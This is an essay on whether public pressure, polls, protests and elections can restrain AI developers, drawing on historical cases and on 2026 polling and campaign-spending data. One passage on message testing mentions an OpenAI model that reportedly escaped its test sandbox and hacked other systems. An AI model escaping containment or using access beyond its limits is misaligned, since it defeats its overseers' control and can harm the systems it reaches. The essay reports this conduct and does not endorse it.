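In *The Great Boomdoggle*, Suisman treats the sonic boom as the key to this victory. Primack and von Hippel agree that noise and pollution first drew attention to the aircraft, but they think Congress dropped it mainly because money was short and the project looked like a bad investment. Both explanations could be right if the booms drew legislators' attention and the economics gave them a respectable reason to change their votes. George Eads, a young economist, helped by drawing a map showing that all but a few states would pay more in taxes for the airliner than they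 would receive in contracts.

AI differs from the airliner in who pays for it. The airliner depended on public money, so Congress could stop it by declining to provide more. Private investors pay for most frontier AI, so Congress would have to pass a law to restrain it. Most proposals to change policy fail, so the need for Congress to act helped the airliner's opponents and now helps AI developers.

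### Genetically modified crops

British supermarkets at first welcomed genetically modified (GM) food. In the late 1990s Sainsbury's and Safeway sold GM tomato purée beside the ordinary kind, clearly labelled and about 18% cheaper, according to The Conversation's *Whatever happened to bans on GM produce in British supermarkets*. Then newspapers began writing about "Frankenstein foods", and worried customers jammed the supermarkets' telephone lines. In March 1999 Sainsbury's announced that it would remove GM ingredients from all its own-brand products, and by July it had done so. By December GM ingredients were hard to find in any supermarket's own-brand food, according to Houchin (1999), *Supermarkets raise resistance to GMproduce*.

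Murphy and Levidow, in *Introduction*, describe how public protests led large food retailers to drop genetically modified (GM) ingredients, after which European Union politicians imposed an unofficial moratorium on new approvals in 1999 to regain control. A retailer could drop GM ingredients without establishing that they were dangerous, as long as it saw that many customers disliked them and few would miss them. Phoning a retailer to complain also took much less effort than joining a campaign, and a handful of company buyers could then decide for millions of people.

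The moratorium lasted until 2004, when the European Commission approved imports of a GM sweetcorn. DW's *Europe Lifts GM Food Ban Despite Public Opposition* reports that most European consumers still opposed such products. A year later, national ministers refused to lift some member states' bans on crops the Commission had approved, according to the Pew Initiative on Food and Biotechnology. By then restraint depended less on consumer opinion, because governments could block GM crops and were willing to do so.

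Shoppers lost little by boycotting GM purée, because they could pick up the next can instead and most of the benefit from GM crops went to farmers. People who use AI benefit directly, so they have more to lose from a boycott. Refusing to use a chatbot also does little to protect anyone from a catastrophe caused by somebody else's model. The nearest equivalent to the supermarkets may be the large companies and government departments that buy AI, a few of which could insist on safety tests before signing a contract. But they would have no influence over models that developers kept for their own use.

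### The nuclear freeze

Around 1980 the American disarmament researcher Randall Forsberg proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* says that most of the public came to support the idea, along with mainstream churches, professional bodies and unions. Macmillan's *The Nuclear Freeze Movement* reports that about 750,000 people rallied for it in New York in 1982, and that ten states and 37 cities and counties, with 30% of American voters between them, held referendums on a freeze that autumn. Most of the referendums passed comfortably, but none bound the government.

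The House of Representatives rejected an immediate freeze by two votes. It later passed a freeze resolution, which stalled in the Republican Senate, as Common Dreams' *Framing Matters* (2012) recounts. President Reagan had proposed a missile shield in March 1983, two months before the House passed that resolution, which gave voters a different answer to the same fear. He easily won re-election in 1984 against a party whose platform included the freeze. Many people who supported a freeze must have voted on other issues.

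The movement may still have influenced Reagan. Wittner argues that public protest helped push his administration into arms talks. In *The Surprising Effect of the Nuclear Freeze Movement*, he finds the first signs of this early in 1981, when West European leaders were pressing for negotiations over medium-range missiles. That is better evidence that allied governments, which had protesters of their own, influenced Reagan than that the American campaign did, since it was only beginning. Another explanation for the later treaties is that Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in 1985. The history *The Other Eighties* concludes that the movement had more influence than popular accounts allow but failed to turn its support into definite policies.

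Two governments owned nearly all the weapons that the freeze would have covered, and each could count the other's missile silos from space. An agreement on AI would have to cover many companies in several countries, and inspectors cannot see a training run in satellite photographs. AI should be easier to restrain in one way, because a government can impose rules on the companies within its borders without waiting for a foreign power to agree, though it may fear that acting alone will leave it behind.

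### Nuclear power

American nuclear power had several opponents at once, and scholars still disagree about which mattered. One was a group of residents who objected to a plant at Calvert Cliffs in Maryland. A 1969 law required federal agencies to weigh the environmental effects of their decisions, but the Atomic Energy Commission, which licensed reactors, had told its hearing boards to ignore these effects unless somebody raised them.

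In *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee, Inc. v. U.S. Atomic Energy Commission* (1971), the D.C. Circuit ruled that the commission had to examine environmental effects itself. The judges thought it "unrealistic to assume that there will always be an intervenor" with enough information, energy and money to object. The ruling addressed the free-rider problem by making publicly paid officials responsible for looking for danger. It governed how the commission reached decisions and gave the judges little power over the decisions themselves. Even so, the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 3* calls it a landmark that affected every later plant.

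Residents near other proposed plants, such as Diablo Canyon in California and Seabrook in New Hampshire, taught themselves reactor engineering and regulatory law to challenge each design. In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. According to The Nation's *After Three Mile Island*, regulators then wrote more rules and enforced them more strictly.

Electricity companies were already cancelling reactors before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Koomey and Hultman (2011), in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*, found that about 40% of all cancellations came before that year. Many people believe the accident ended the industry's growth, and Poberejsky and Gex (2024) argue that it did so by turning the public against nuclear energy. But the last new order came in 1978, and companies eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered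 after 1973. Demand for electricity grew by about 7% a year until the oil crisis of 1973, and by around 3% a year afterwards. Companies aimed for 15–20% more capacity than peak demand required, but by 1975 they had 35% more. Interest rates reached about 20% around the time of the accident, which made borrowing ruinously expensive for anyone building a plant that took years to finish.

The dates support Koomey and Hultman, since an accident in 1979 cannot explain why orders had dried up by 1978, though it may help explain why they did not resume. The causes of rising costs are harder to separate. *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) estimates that construction costs more than doubled each time the industry's total capacity doubled. Between 1976 and 1987, 72% of the increase came from indirect costs, such as engineering services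 and site supervision. The Institute for Progress cites the same figure in arguing that regulation made plants too expensive. Eash-Gates and colleagues attribute the increase only partly to safety rules, and also to falling productivity and designs that kept changing during construction. Objectors and courts helped to bring about some of the rules, so these causes overlap. But costs also rose in France, which had no accident like Three Mile Island.

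Nuclear power was vulnerable because each plant needed a site, a licence and years of borrowing, and an electricity company that abandoned a plant could burn coal instead. AI depends on data centres, which also need sites and attract local opposition. But a developer can move its computing to another state or country far more easily than an electricity company can move a power station away from its customers.

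### When restraint is a mistake

After the Fukushima accident in Japan in 2011, Germany immediately shut almost half of its nuclear plants and decided to close the rest by 2022. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2019), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, found that coal plants and imported electricity replaced most of the lost power. They put the cost to society at about $12 billion a year. More than 70% of this came from an estimated 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution, a figure quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020).

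In the version published in 2022, Jarvis and colleagues reduced the cost to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year. Most of it still came from deaths, so the figure of 1,100 may also be too high, unless they changed only the value they placed on each death. They still concluded that policymakers would have had to overestimate the risk or cost of a nuclear accident significantly to think the closures worthwhile.

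If closing Germany's reactors causes 1,100 deaths a year and a serious accident would kill 10,000 people, the closures save lives overall only if they prevent such an accident more often than about once every nine years. Even if the closures caused only 300 deaths a year, they would have to prevent one about every 33 years. Worldwide, at most one reactor accident has been that deadly, at Chernobyl in 1986.

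Fukushima drew attention to reactors, while coal smoke went on killing people one at a time, and no one could say which patients would have lived without it. Officials are likewise less likely to be blamed for refusing a useful product than for approving a dangerous one. Tantibanchachai reports that the FDA approved an average of 46.2 new drugs a year before the 1962 law and 15.7 a year in the following decade. Critics argued that the law was holding back useful medicines. Some of the missing drugs presumably did not work, and the new test was meant to keep those out, but a patient who dies for lack of an unapproved drug seldom knows whom to blame.

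The same calculation is much harder for AI because there is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to estimate the risk, and the benefits that a refusal could delay, such as medical research, are also hard to count. One reason to favour caution is that human extinction would be permanent, whereas a government can reverse an unnecessary ban, though not the deaths it caused in the meantime.

### Where mass attention mattered

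Kelsey needed no public support, because the law already let her refuse approval and her superiors backed her. Lee DuBridge, Nixon's science adviser, probably understood the faults of the supersonic airliner as well as Kelsey understood the gaps in the thalidomide file, but he could only advise the president. In March 1969 he wrote privately that the government should not subsidise the aircraft. A year later, after Nixon had made up his mind, DuBridge endorsed it and told a congressman, "I am a soldier."

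Mass attention mattered more when campaigners wanted to create a new legal power, as Kefauver did in 1962, or to make officials use one they already had, as with the airliner. European shoppers didn't need to change the law because supermarkets could act at once. In Cambridge, a few hundred interested residents were apparently enough.

The freeze movement had far more supporters than Shurcliff did and achieved less, partly because more people had to agree. The airliner needed new money from both houses of Congress, so a majority in either could stop it. A binding freeze needed the agreement of the House, the Senate, the president and the Soviet government. A new federal law to restrain AI developers would ordinarily need the House, the Senate and the president. An agency with the power to withhold approval could act on its own, although somebody would first have to win the political fight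 to set it up.

### The technologies nobody restrained

These six cases are a poor sample because they are famous for attempts to restrain the technology, most of which succeeded. Leaded petrol went on sale in the United States in 1923, and health experts were warning about it within two years, but a complete ban for road vehicles took effect only in 1996. A historian looking for successful restraint would overlook those seven decades.

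Looking only at the technologies that society restrained can make a useless safeguard look effective. Suppose society restrained ten of 100 dangerous technologies, and eight of those ten had a regulator. Those ten cases alone would suggest that regulators work. But if 80 of the 100 had a regulator, society restrained 10% of the technologies with a regulator (eight of 80) and 10% of those without one (two of 20), so the regulators made no difference.

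Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing places that treated the same technology differently. Thalidomide was on sale in 46 countries and caused more than 10,000 birth defects worldwide, while the United States had only the cases from the company's trial and from tablets brought in from abroad. This is good evidence that refusing to approve the drug saved many children. It is weaker evidence for the American system as a whole, because another reviewer might have let the 60-day review period run out. Helen Taussig, the paediatric heart specialist who publicised the danger, was convinced that the system would ordinarily have approved the drug.

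Successful prevention is also easy to miss. If every country had refused to approve thalidomide in 1960, nobody would have learned that it harms foetuses, and few people would have heard of Kelsey. Quiet refusals of this kind leave much less evidence than public campaigns, so the historical record probably exaggerates how often restraint depends on public pressure.

It may also exaggerate how easily people could restrain AI. The supersonic airliner looked likely to lose money, reactors were becoming more expensive, and European shoppers had little use for GM food. Opponents of each were fighting a product with a weak commercial case, but AI's commercial case is not weak. Thalidomide is the exception. Its sales abroad were almost as high as aspirin's, and an official with the legal power to reject it kept it out of American pharmacies.

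## How worried is the public about AI, and does worry lead to action?

AI has a stronger commercial case than the supersonic airliner or GM food had, so people who want to restrain it will probably need more support than the campaigners against those technologies did. Opinion polls already show plenty of support for restraint. There is less evidence about how much AI matters to people compared with other issues, and even less that they act on their concerns.

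### What people think

In four American polls taken between December 2025 and October 2026, most people chose caution, though each poll offered different choices. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports a December poll of 1,001 registered voters. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reports a survey of 1,330 adult citizens, conducted between 17 February and 20 March. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a poll of 1,007 likely voters, conducted on 10 and 11 June by the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation. The most recent poll, by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, appeared on 8 October in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), a month after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic.

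| Choice offered | Answers | Poll |
|---|---|---|
| Develop AI carefully, or rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% and 20% | Fox News |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI, about the right amount, or too much | 65%, 26% and 8% | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
| Compulsory safety standards, or no regulation | 78% and 8% | AI Policy Institute |
| Compulsory safety standards, or a ban on more powerful systems | 66% and 21% | AI Policy Institute |
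| AI is developing too fast, about right, or too slowly | 64%, 27% and 8% | AP-NORC, in the Los Angeles Times |

The AI Policy Institute campaigns for regulation, and its wording favored that side. Its description of the standards mentioned preventing AI from creating biological weapons or escaping human control, while the alternative left all responsibility with users. Across eight wordings, support for federal oversight ranged from 59% to 78%. The choice of wording can apparently raise support by almost 20 points, but a majority favored oversight under all eight. Pollsters who do not campaign for regulation also found majorities in favor of caution.

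Democrats favor restraining AI more than Republicans do, though the gap is modest by American standards. In the Annenberg survey, 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans said the government had done too little. Poll results on age conflict. AP-NORC found more concern among people under 30 than among those over 60, while the AI Policy Institute found that 73% of voters aged 65 or older were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 41% of those under 35. This may be because the polls asked different questions, since a young person can be excited about a chatbot and still think the technology is moving too fast.

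Outside the United States, most people also want regulation, but they disagree about what kind. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. They showed each person pairs of imaginary regulations and asked which was better. Each regulation put either safety or innovation first, relied on either government or technology companies, and applied either nationally or internationally. This let them estimate how much each feature affected people's choices.

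People in the experiment had to choose between two regulations, and they were 12 percentage points more likely to choose one that put safety first than one that put innovation first. Safety-first proposals therefore won about 56% of the time and innovation-first proposals about 44%. The preferences for government over companies and for international over national rules were only about a quarter as strong. The 56 to 44 split is much milder than the AI Policy Institute's 78 to 8, partly because people in this experiment could not choose to have no regulation.

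The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States. It was modest in India and too small to distinguish from chance in China. Brazilians slightly preferred to let technology companies regulate themselves. Americans had no clear preference between national and international rules, which doesn't help campaigners who want a treaty.

### What people worry about

People who call AI risky are often worried about something other than catastrophe. In the Pew Research Center's *Americans on the risks, benefits of AI* (2025), 57% of American adults rated AI's risks to society as high. When Pew asked them to give the main reason in their own words, the most common answer, from 27%, was that AI erodes human abilities and relationships, for example by making people lazy. Another 18% mentioned false information, and 17% doubted that people could control AI. That last group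 is about one in ten of all adults, and some of them were worried about slow regulation rather than machines escaping human control.

A year later, about eight in ten Americans told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. The security incidents and warnings of summer 2026 may explain some of the difference. But Pew left people to think of a reason themselves, while AP-NORC named the goal and asked how important it was. Many people who would never bring up losing control of AI will agree that it matters when someone else does. Their concern resembles V. O. Key's latent opinion, which politicians can underestimate because voters don't bring it up.

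### How much it matters to them

People who rate keeping AI under control as highly important may not put it ahead of other goals. AP-NORC's respondents, who did not have to choose between goals, thought protecting workers was about as important as keeping AI under control, and most also gave high ratings to limiting environmental harm and growing the economy.

Suppose that 100 voters all rate AI as very important, but each cares more about prices, health care and housing. A poll that asks them to rate AI's importance will show that 100% think it very important, while one that asks for their top three issues will show that 0% name AI. Both figures are correct, but the second is a better guide to how they will vote.

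People's answers also depend on the alternative they are offered. When the AI Policy Institute asked people whether they would ban a local data centre built without any AI-specific rules, 57% said they would. When the alternative was a data centre with compulsory safeguards, support for the ban fell to 38%. A newspaper could accurately report either that most voters want to ban data centres or that most do not. Some surveys try to include a drawback. ITPro's *British public deeply fearful of AI* reports research by King's College London in which two-thirds of the public wanted AI companies closely regulated even if this slowed development. But "slower development" is vague, and most people probably expect the companies to bear the consequences.

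Politicians' behaviour also gives some indication of how much voters care about AI, since politicians have good reason to find out. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) examined party programmes and party leaders' Facebook posts in the United States, Germany and Italy, and found that AI and automation did not feature prominently in either. The programmes date from 2022 to 2025, before American candidates began campaigning on AI. The paper also cites research by Borwein and others, which found that voters were less drawn to candidates who promised to protect workers from automation than to those who promised to protect them from offshoring.

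If both candidates look equally far from a voter's own position on AI, the issue cannot affect her choice, however much she cares about it. Many Americans seem to see little difference between the two sides. Few respondents to an AP-NORC poll thought either party had an advantage on AI. The Annenberg survey asked whether Kamala Harris would have done better than Donald Trump in eight policy areas, and 24% answered "about the same" on AI regulation, the highest share for any area. On immigration, only 7% of Democrats and 6% of Republicans gave that answer.

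### An experiment with political messages

Politicians might turn worry into action by talking about AI more. Battiston and colleagues tested this on 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. The researchers registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards.

Researchers randomly divided people into four groups. One group read nothing, and each of the others read a short statement about automation and AI by an imaginary politician. The optimistic politician predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised to promote the technology. The pessimistic one predicted fewer jobs and worse conditions, and promised to protect workers. The balanced one called the future uncertain and promised to do both. Everyone then said whether they would sign one of three Change.org petitions, each matching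 one of the statements, and whether politicians should intervene.

Among people who read none of the statements, 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 45% were willing to sign a petition. The statements changed these figures as follows:

| Statement | Wanted politicians to intervene | Willing to sign any petition |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | Down 2.6 points | Down 3 points |
| Balanced | Up 4 points | Down 3.5 points |
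| Pessimistic | Up 6.7 points | No significant change |

Battiston and colleagues conclude that making AI a political issue changes people's policy views but reduces their engagement, and that this helps explain why politicians have avoided the subject. Their evidence supports a narrower conclusion, because the pessimistic statement, which is closest to what a campaigner for regulation would say, made people want more intervention and did not measurably discourage them from signing.

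After the balanced statement, almost all of the fall in willingness to sign petitions was for the optimistic one, which called for promoting AI, so campaigners for restraint would have little reason to regret it. After the optimistic statement, most of the fall was for the pessimistic petition. The experiment therefore gives politicians little reason to avoid warning people about AI, but it suggests that a developer could weaken its opponents with optimistic advertising. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) similarly found that positive messages about AI's effect on the environment reduced Americans' support for regulation and increased their support for subsidies.

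The experiment's design may have reduced willingness to sign. Anyone who read a statement had to answer questions about it correctly before going on, and some people gave up at that point. Battiston and colleagues adjusted for differences between those who stayed in each group, and their results became slightly stronger. But the people who stayed may have been more tired or irritated than those who had read nothing. All three statements were followed by questions, so the extra work cannot easily explain why their effects differed, but it could have hidden a small increase in willingness to sign after the pessimistic statement.

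The gap between intention and action was much larger than any effect of the messages. About 43% of all participants said they would sign a petition, but only about 3% signed when they reached a link to it at the end of the survey. Battiston and colleagues calculate that the same rate across the whole US population would produce 6.8 million signatures. That estimate is very optimistic, because most people will never be shown a petition in a paid survey.

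The effect on policy views did not last either. Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of the participants again about two months later and found no remaining differences between the groups. About half said they had become politically active on the subject or would, but most of them meant talking about it with family, friends and colleagues. The statements dealt with jobs and the economy, so the experiment cannot show how people would respond to a politician who warned of catastrophe.

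### Catastrophe or everyday harm?

Campaigners have disagreed for years about whether to talk about human extinction or about harms that people can already see. The Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, set out to test this. Its funding proposal on Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, describes a "mobilization gap" between widespread concern about AI and the small number of people who campaign.

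In March 2026 the group reported its trial of 3,467 British adults. Participants read about different harms from AI, and the group then measured how willing they were to act. On its index, environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58, damage to human relationships 38 and human extinction 14, the lowest of all. The scores are relative, so 14 does not mean that 14% of people would act on extinction. By the end, more than a quarter of the participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation.

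That is roughly nine times the share who signed in Battiston and colleagues' experiment. The British participants had spent time reading about harms, and their petition asked for regulation, while Battiston and colleagues offered three petitions, including one in favour of AI. Neither figure is a good estimate of how many people would sign outside a study, but together they suggest that how an organiser asks can matter a lot.

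In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and also found that extinction was the weakest theme, while jobs and harm to children were the strongest. They suggest that extinction messages are weak because people avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate exponential growth, and don't connect stories of extinction with their own lives. Olson's theory offers another reason, which is that a parent can take a chatbot away from her child but has only a tiny chance of preventing human extinction, whatever she does.

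Neuroscience News' *People Worry More About Today’s AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes* describes an experiment in which researchers showed different accounts of AI to more than 10,000 people. Warnings of future catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but did not seem to make them less worried about present harms, which still concerned them more.

People can also change their minds about extinction if they have time to hear the argument. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, after a talk and discussion on the subject held by Harvard University, the audience's median estimate of the risk from unimpeded AI development rose from 50% to 70%. Those who had known least about the subject changed their estimates most. But people who choose to attend such a talk are unusual, as their initial estimate of 50% suggests, and the survey measured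 their beliefs, not what they did next.

The best evidence that warnings of extinction can change behaviour comes from Britain in September 2026, after the warnings from Coxon and Evan Hubinger. LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings* reports an Opinium poll in which almost one in four adults said such warnings had led them to stop using AI or use it less. Most had only cut back, and people don't always know why they changed a habit. Still, the response was much stronger than the message trials would suggest. The trials tested messages that people read in a survey, while the September warnings filled the news for weeks and came from people inside the industry, who may be more persuasive because they have something to lose.

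Campaigners may be able to combine the two approaches. In July and August 2026, the consultancy Engagious tested messages on focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women (*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests*, 2026). The most convincing story began with jobs, data centres, privacy and harm to children, moved on to an OpenAI model that had escaped its sandbox (a closed environment for testing) and hacked other systems, and then turned to future catastrophes. This order makes sense because the escape gives listeners a real event from which to imagine a worse one. However, focus groups are too small to show how the wider public would respond, and these ones measured reactions to a message rather than action.

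The computer scientist Andrew Ng, in *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, objects to message testing itself. He disagrees with people who sincerely fear extinction but respects them. He does not respect organisations that search for whatever will turn the public against AI. He thinks, for instance, that people already greatly overestimate the environmental damage data centres do. Even someone who wants strict regulation has reason to share part of his concern, because the harm that moves people most may not be the most serious one. A campaign about data centres' water use could win a good water law that does nothing to stop a model from helping someone build a biological weapon.

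### What people do

King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* reports that 42% of 2,055 British adults surveyed in June 2026 said they deliberately limited their use of AI. Their main reasons were more ordinary than fear of extinction. According to To Thema Online's *4 στους 10 γυρίζουν την πλάτη στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, a Greek report on the same survey, 29% mentioned privacy, security or compliance with rules, and 22% preferred to keep working as they already did.

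Americans have become more worried about AI and use it more. By December 2025, 63% of the voters in the Fox News poll were extremely or very worried about AI, up seven points in two years. The share using it at least once a month had risen six points in six months, to 48%. These trends are compatible, since a worker may think AI is dangerous and still need it to keep up with her colleagues.

Using AI less puts little pressure on a developer unless many paying customers do it. A company may lose no money when someone gives up a free chatbot. Legislators also cannot tell whether that person quit over privacy, fear of extinction or disappointment with the product, so they do not learn what she wants them to do.

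Few of the people who worry about AI have protested against it. In February 2026 campaigners marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google in the largest AI protest Britain had yet seen. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* puts the crowd at about 300 at its peak, while one organiser counted 500 over the whole day. A protest the previous summer had drawn a few dozen. In September's Opinium poll, 37% of British adults wanted to pause development of the most powerful systems until there were stronger safeguards, and another 18% wanted to stop it altogether. Some of them may have formed that view after the march, but London surely had far more than 500 sympathisers in February.

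### Which kind of indifference fits AI?

Few Americans are like Walter, who had never heard of the danger. In the Annenberg survey, 78% had heard at least a moderate amount about AI. They may know little about how it works. Of the people Battiston and colleagues questioned without showing them a statement, only 24% knew that chatbots such as ChatGPT work by prediction. But people do not need to know this to want regulation, which most already support. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people who knew more about AI supported regulating it more strongly. Better information might therefore add some support, but this finding does not explain why existing supporters do not act.

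Unsettled views like Dana's are more common when people have to choose a particular policy. Americans consistently favour caution, but when Fox News asked who should oversee AI, 28% chose the technology industry, 26% state governments and 24% Congress. Those figures give little guidance to a legislator who wants to do what voters ask. In China and India, even the preference for safety over innovation is weak or uncertain.

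On catastrophic risk, much of the American and British public is probably most like Joan, who wants regulation but cares more about other things. When a pollster mentions the risk, people agree that it matters, but they seldom raise it themselves and they respond more strongly to other harms. This evidence is indirect, because a weak response to a message about extinction could also mean that people don't believe it, or that they believe it but see no point in acting.

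Some people see no point in acting. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main fear was losing his job to self-driving trucks, and added, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." AI matters a great deal to Theusch, so his inaction looks more like Marcus's resignation than Joan's preoccupation with other things. In the King's College London survey, 70% of British adults thought it would be difficult or impossible to avoid AI even if they wanted to. That measures how they see their choices as consumers, and they may feel less helpless as voters.

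The public is least indifferent to AI when it means building a data centre nearby. In the Annenberg survey, 49% of Americans opposed a new data centre in their area and 21% supported one. Opponents of a data centre, like opponents of nuclear plants, know when and where to object.

To learn why some people who want AI regulated have done nothing about it, pollsters could ask them whether they have been too busy with other problems or think nothing they did would make a difference.

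## Can parties and elections restrain AI developers?

Someone too busy to campaign for AI regulation may still vote, and a political party can do much of the rest for her. The best test so far is the American midterm election of November 2026, the first national election in which many candidates campaigned on AI. Democrats attacked the industry more often than Republicans did and won both houses of Congress, but it is much less clear that they won because of AI.

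### What a party can do for inattentive voters

It takes voters far less effort to find out which party promises to restrain AI developers than to study AI bills or compare individual candidates. Party leaders, like other policy entrepreneurs, also have private reasons to take up a neglected cause. Since a party usually outlasts its politicians, voters can punish it for a broken promise even after the politician who made the promise has retired.

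Parties also bundle issues. Joan wants AI regulated but votes on housing and health. If the party she already prefers promises to regulate AI, her vote will help to elect legislators who do so. But the party gains little from promising this, because it has her vote anyway.

Suppose Joan gives housing a weight of 0.5, health 0.4 and AI 0.1. She scores each party by multiplying its distance from her position on each issue by that issue's weight, then adding the results. Party A is 1 away from her on housing and health but 8 away on AI, for a total of 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.7. Party B is 3 away on housing and health and only 1 away on AI, for a total of 1.5 + 1.2 + 0.1 = 2.8. She votes for Party A because its total is lower. If Party A adopted her exact view of AI, its total would drop to 0.9 and she would still vote for it. AI changes votes only among people who find the parties about equally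 good on everything else, though in a close election there may be enough of them to matter.

A party may avoid the issue of AI because its supporters disagree about it. Republicans had this problem in 2026. President Trump strongly supported building data centres, but 52% of Republicans opposed having one in their community, according to the August survey behind Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026). Republican candidates who took a side therefore risked annoying either the president or half their voters.

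Donors can also give a party reason to keep quiet. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026) report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who invest heavily in AI, contributed $116 million over the election cycle, mainly to Republicans. OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna contributed $50 million, also mainly to Republican campaigns.

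Even a party with united supporters and no such donors can't be sure that voters will reward it. No Democratic election advert mentioned data centres between 2020 and 2024, but 659 did in the 2026 cycle, according to ynet's *תבוסה לענקיות ה-AI* (2026), an Israeli article based on reporting by Politico. Democrats had waited until the public was angry, which is safer for a party but does little to draw attention to a risk that voters have not yet noticed.

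An opponent may also copy a popular position. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, had said his state would be the "epicenter of AI development". As opposition grew, he announced that Texas would stop issuing permits for new data centres. His Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, called this a pause "in name only", and the campaign group Public Citizen found that the state was still issuing some permits. Hinojosa won, but she would have had less to gain from the issue if voters had believed Abbott.

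### Leading the Future and Public First

Most of the AI industry's campaign money passed through super PACs, American political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs founded in August 2025, wants light regulation and a single national law that overrides state laws. According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), the network followed the example of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which raised a very large fund, spent it against candidates who wanted strict rules, and rewarded allies in both parties. This strategy can work even where the network spends nothing, because a legislator who has watched it attack a colleague may decide not to regulate AI.

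Gage (2026) reports in *The AI factions* that Andreessen and Horowitz each gave Leading the Future $25 million, and that the Brockmans together gave $25 million. Public First, a rival network that started a few months later, supports candidates of both parties who want stricter rules for developers. Anthropic gave $40 million to the network's nonprofit arm, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the network $1 million. Sledge reports that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the company's money on elections. That condition may matter less than it seems, because a gift that pays for the nonprofit's other work can free other donors' money for campaigns.

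Estimates of what the AI groups spent differ by a factor of two. Sledge found that the two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, the elections in which parties choose their candidates. Arab48's *شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي تضخ ملايين الدولارات للتأثير في انتخابات الكونغرس الأميركي* (2026), an Arabic report on Sledge's investigation, adds about $8.5 million for the weeks before the general election. Gage uses a tracker run by the newsletter Transformer, and Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026) uses one run by the writer Molly White. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives the highest spending figures. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) reports what the networks raised, which is much more than they spent.

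| Amount | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $59 million | Spending by the two networks up to late October | Sledge and Arab48 |
| $72 million | Spending for or against candidates by all AI-focused super PACs up to 6 November | Gage |
| $79 million | Spending by AI super PACs on 68 congressional seats | Stan |
| $117 million | At least $54 million by Leading the Future, and over $63 million by Public First on its own count | NDTV Profit |
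| $205 million | Money raised by the two networks | Scripps News |

The lower figures rely on federal records of "independent expenditures", which pay for messages for or against a particular candidate. A network can also spend on politics in other ways. HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026) explains that Leading the Future's nonprofit, Build American AI, can run adverts about issues without naming its donors. Public First gave $3 million to another committee, which supported the California state senator Scott Wiener. Such spending probably explains much of the gap between $72 million and $117 million. The $72 million also includes groups outside the two networks, such as Guardrails Alliance, which campaigns against candidates the industry supports and draws on AI workers and teachers' unions.

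On either count, groups that wanted stricter rules spent more than groups that wanted lighter ones. Gage puts the totals at $44.4 million and $27.9 million. Under Olson's theory, we would expect the opposite, because the interest in safety is diffuse while developers' interest is concentrated. The exception arose largely because Anthropic and its staff paid to promote rules that its rivals' investors opposed. This support for the public is fragile, because Anthropic has its own commercial stake in the rules and could stop paying.

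Even $117 million was less than 1% of the more than $16 billion that candidates and groups raised before the vote. Elon Musk alone spent more than $445 million, according to The Straits Times' *US midterms*, and lost most of his biggest races.

### The Alex Bores primary

More than a third of what the two networks spent on primaries went to one race. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, had co-written the RAISE Act, the state's AI safety law. In 2026 he ran in the Democratic primary for a congressional seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, according to Stan. Sledge gives a slightly lower combined total of $21.3 million.

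Bores lost in June to another state legislator, Micah Lasher. But in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode AI, said that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash had brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. The attacks made him better known by turning a local primary into the country's most prominent fight over AI. But $15 million of advertising in his favor must have helped too, and nobody can tell how he would have done if both networks had stayed out of the race.

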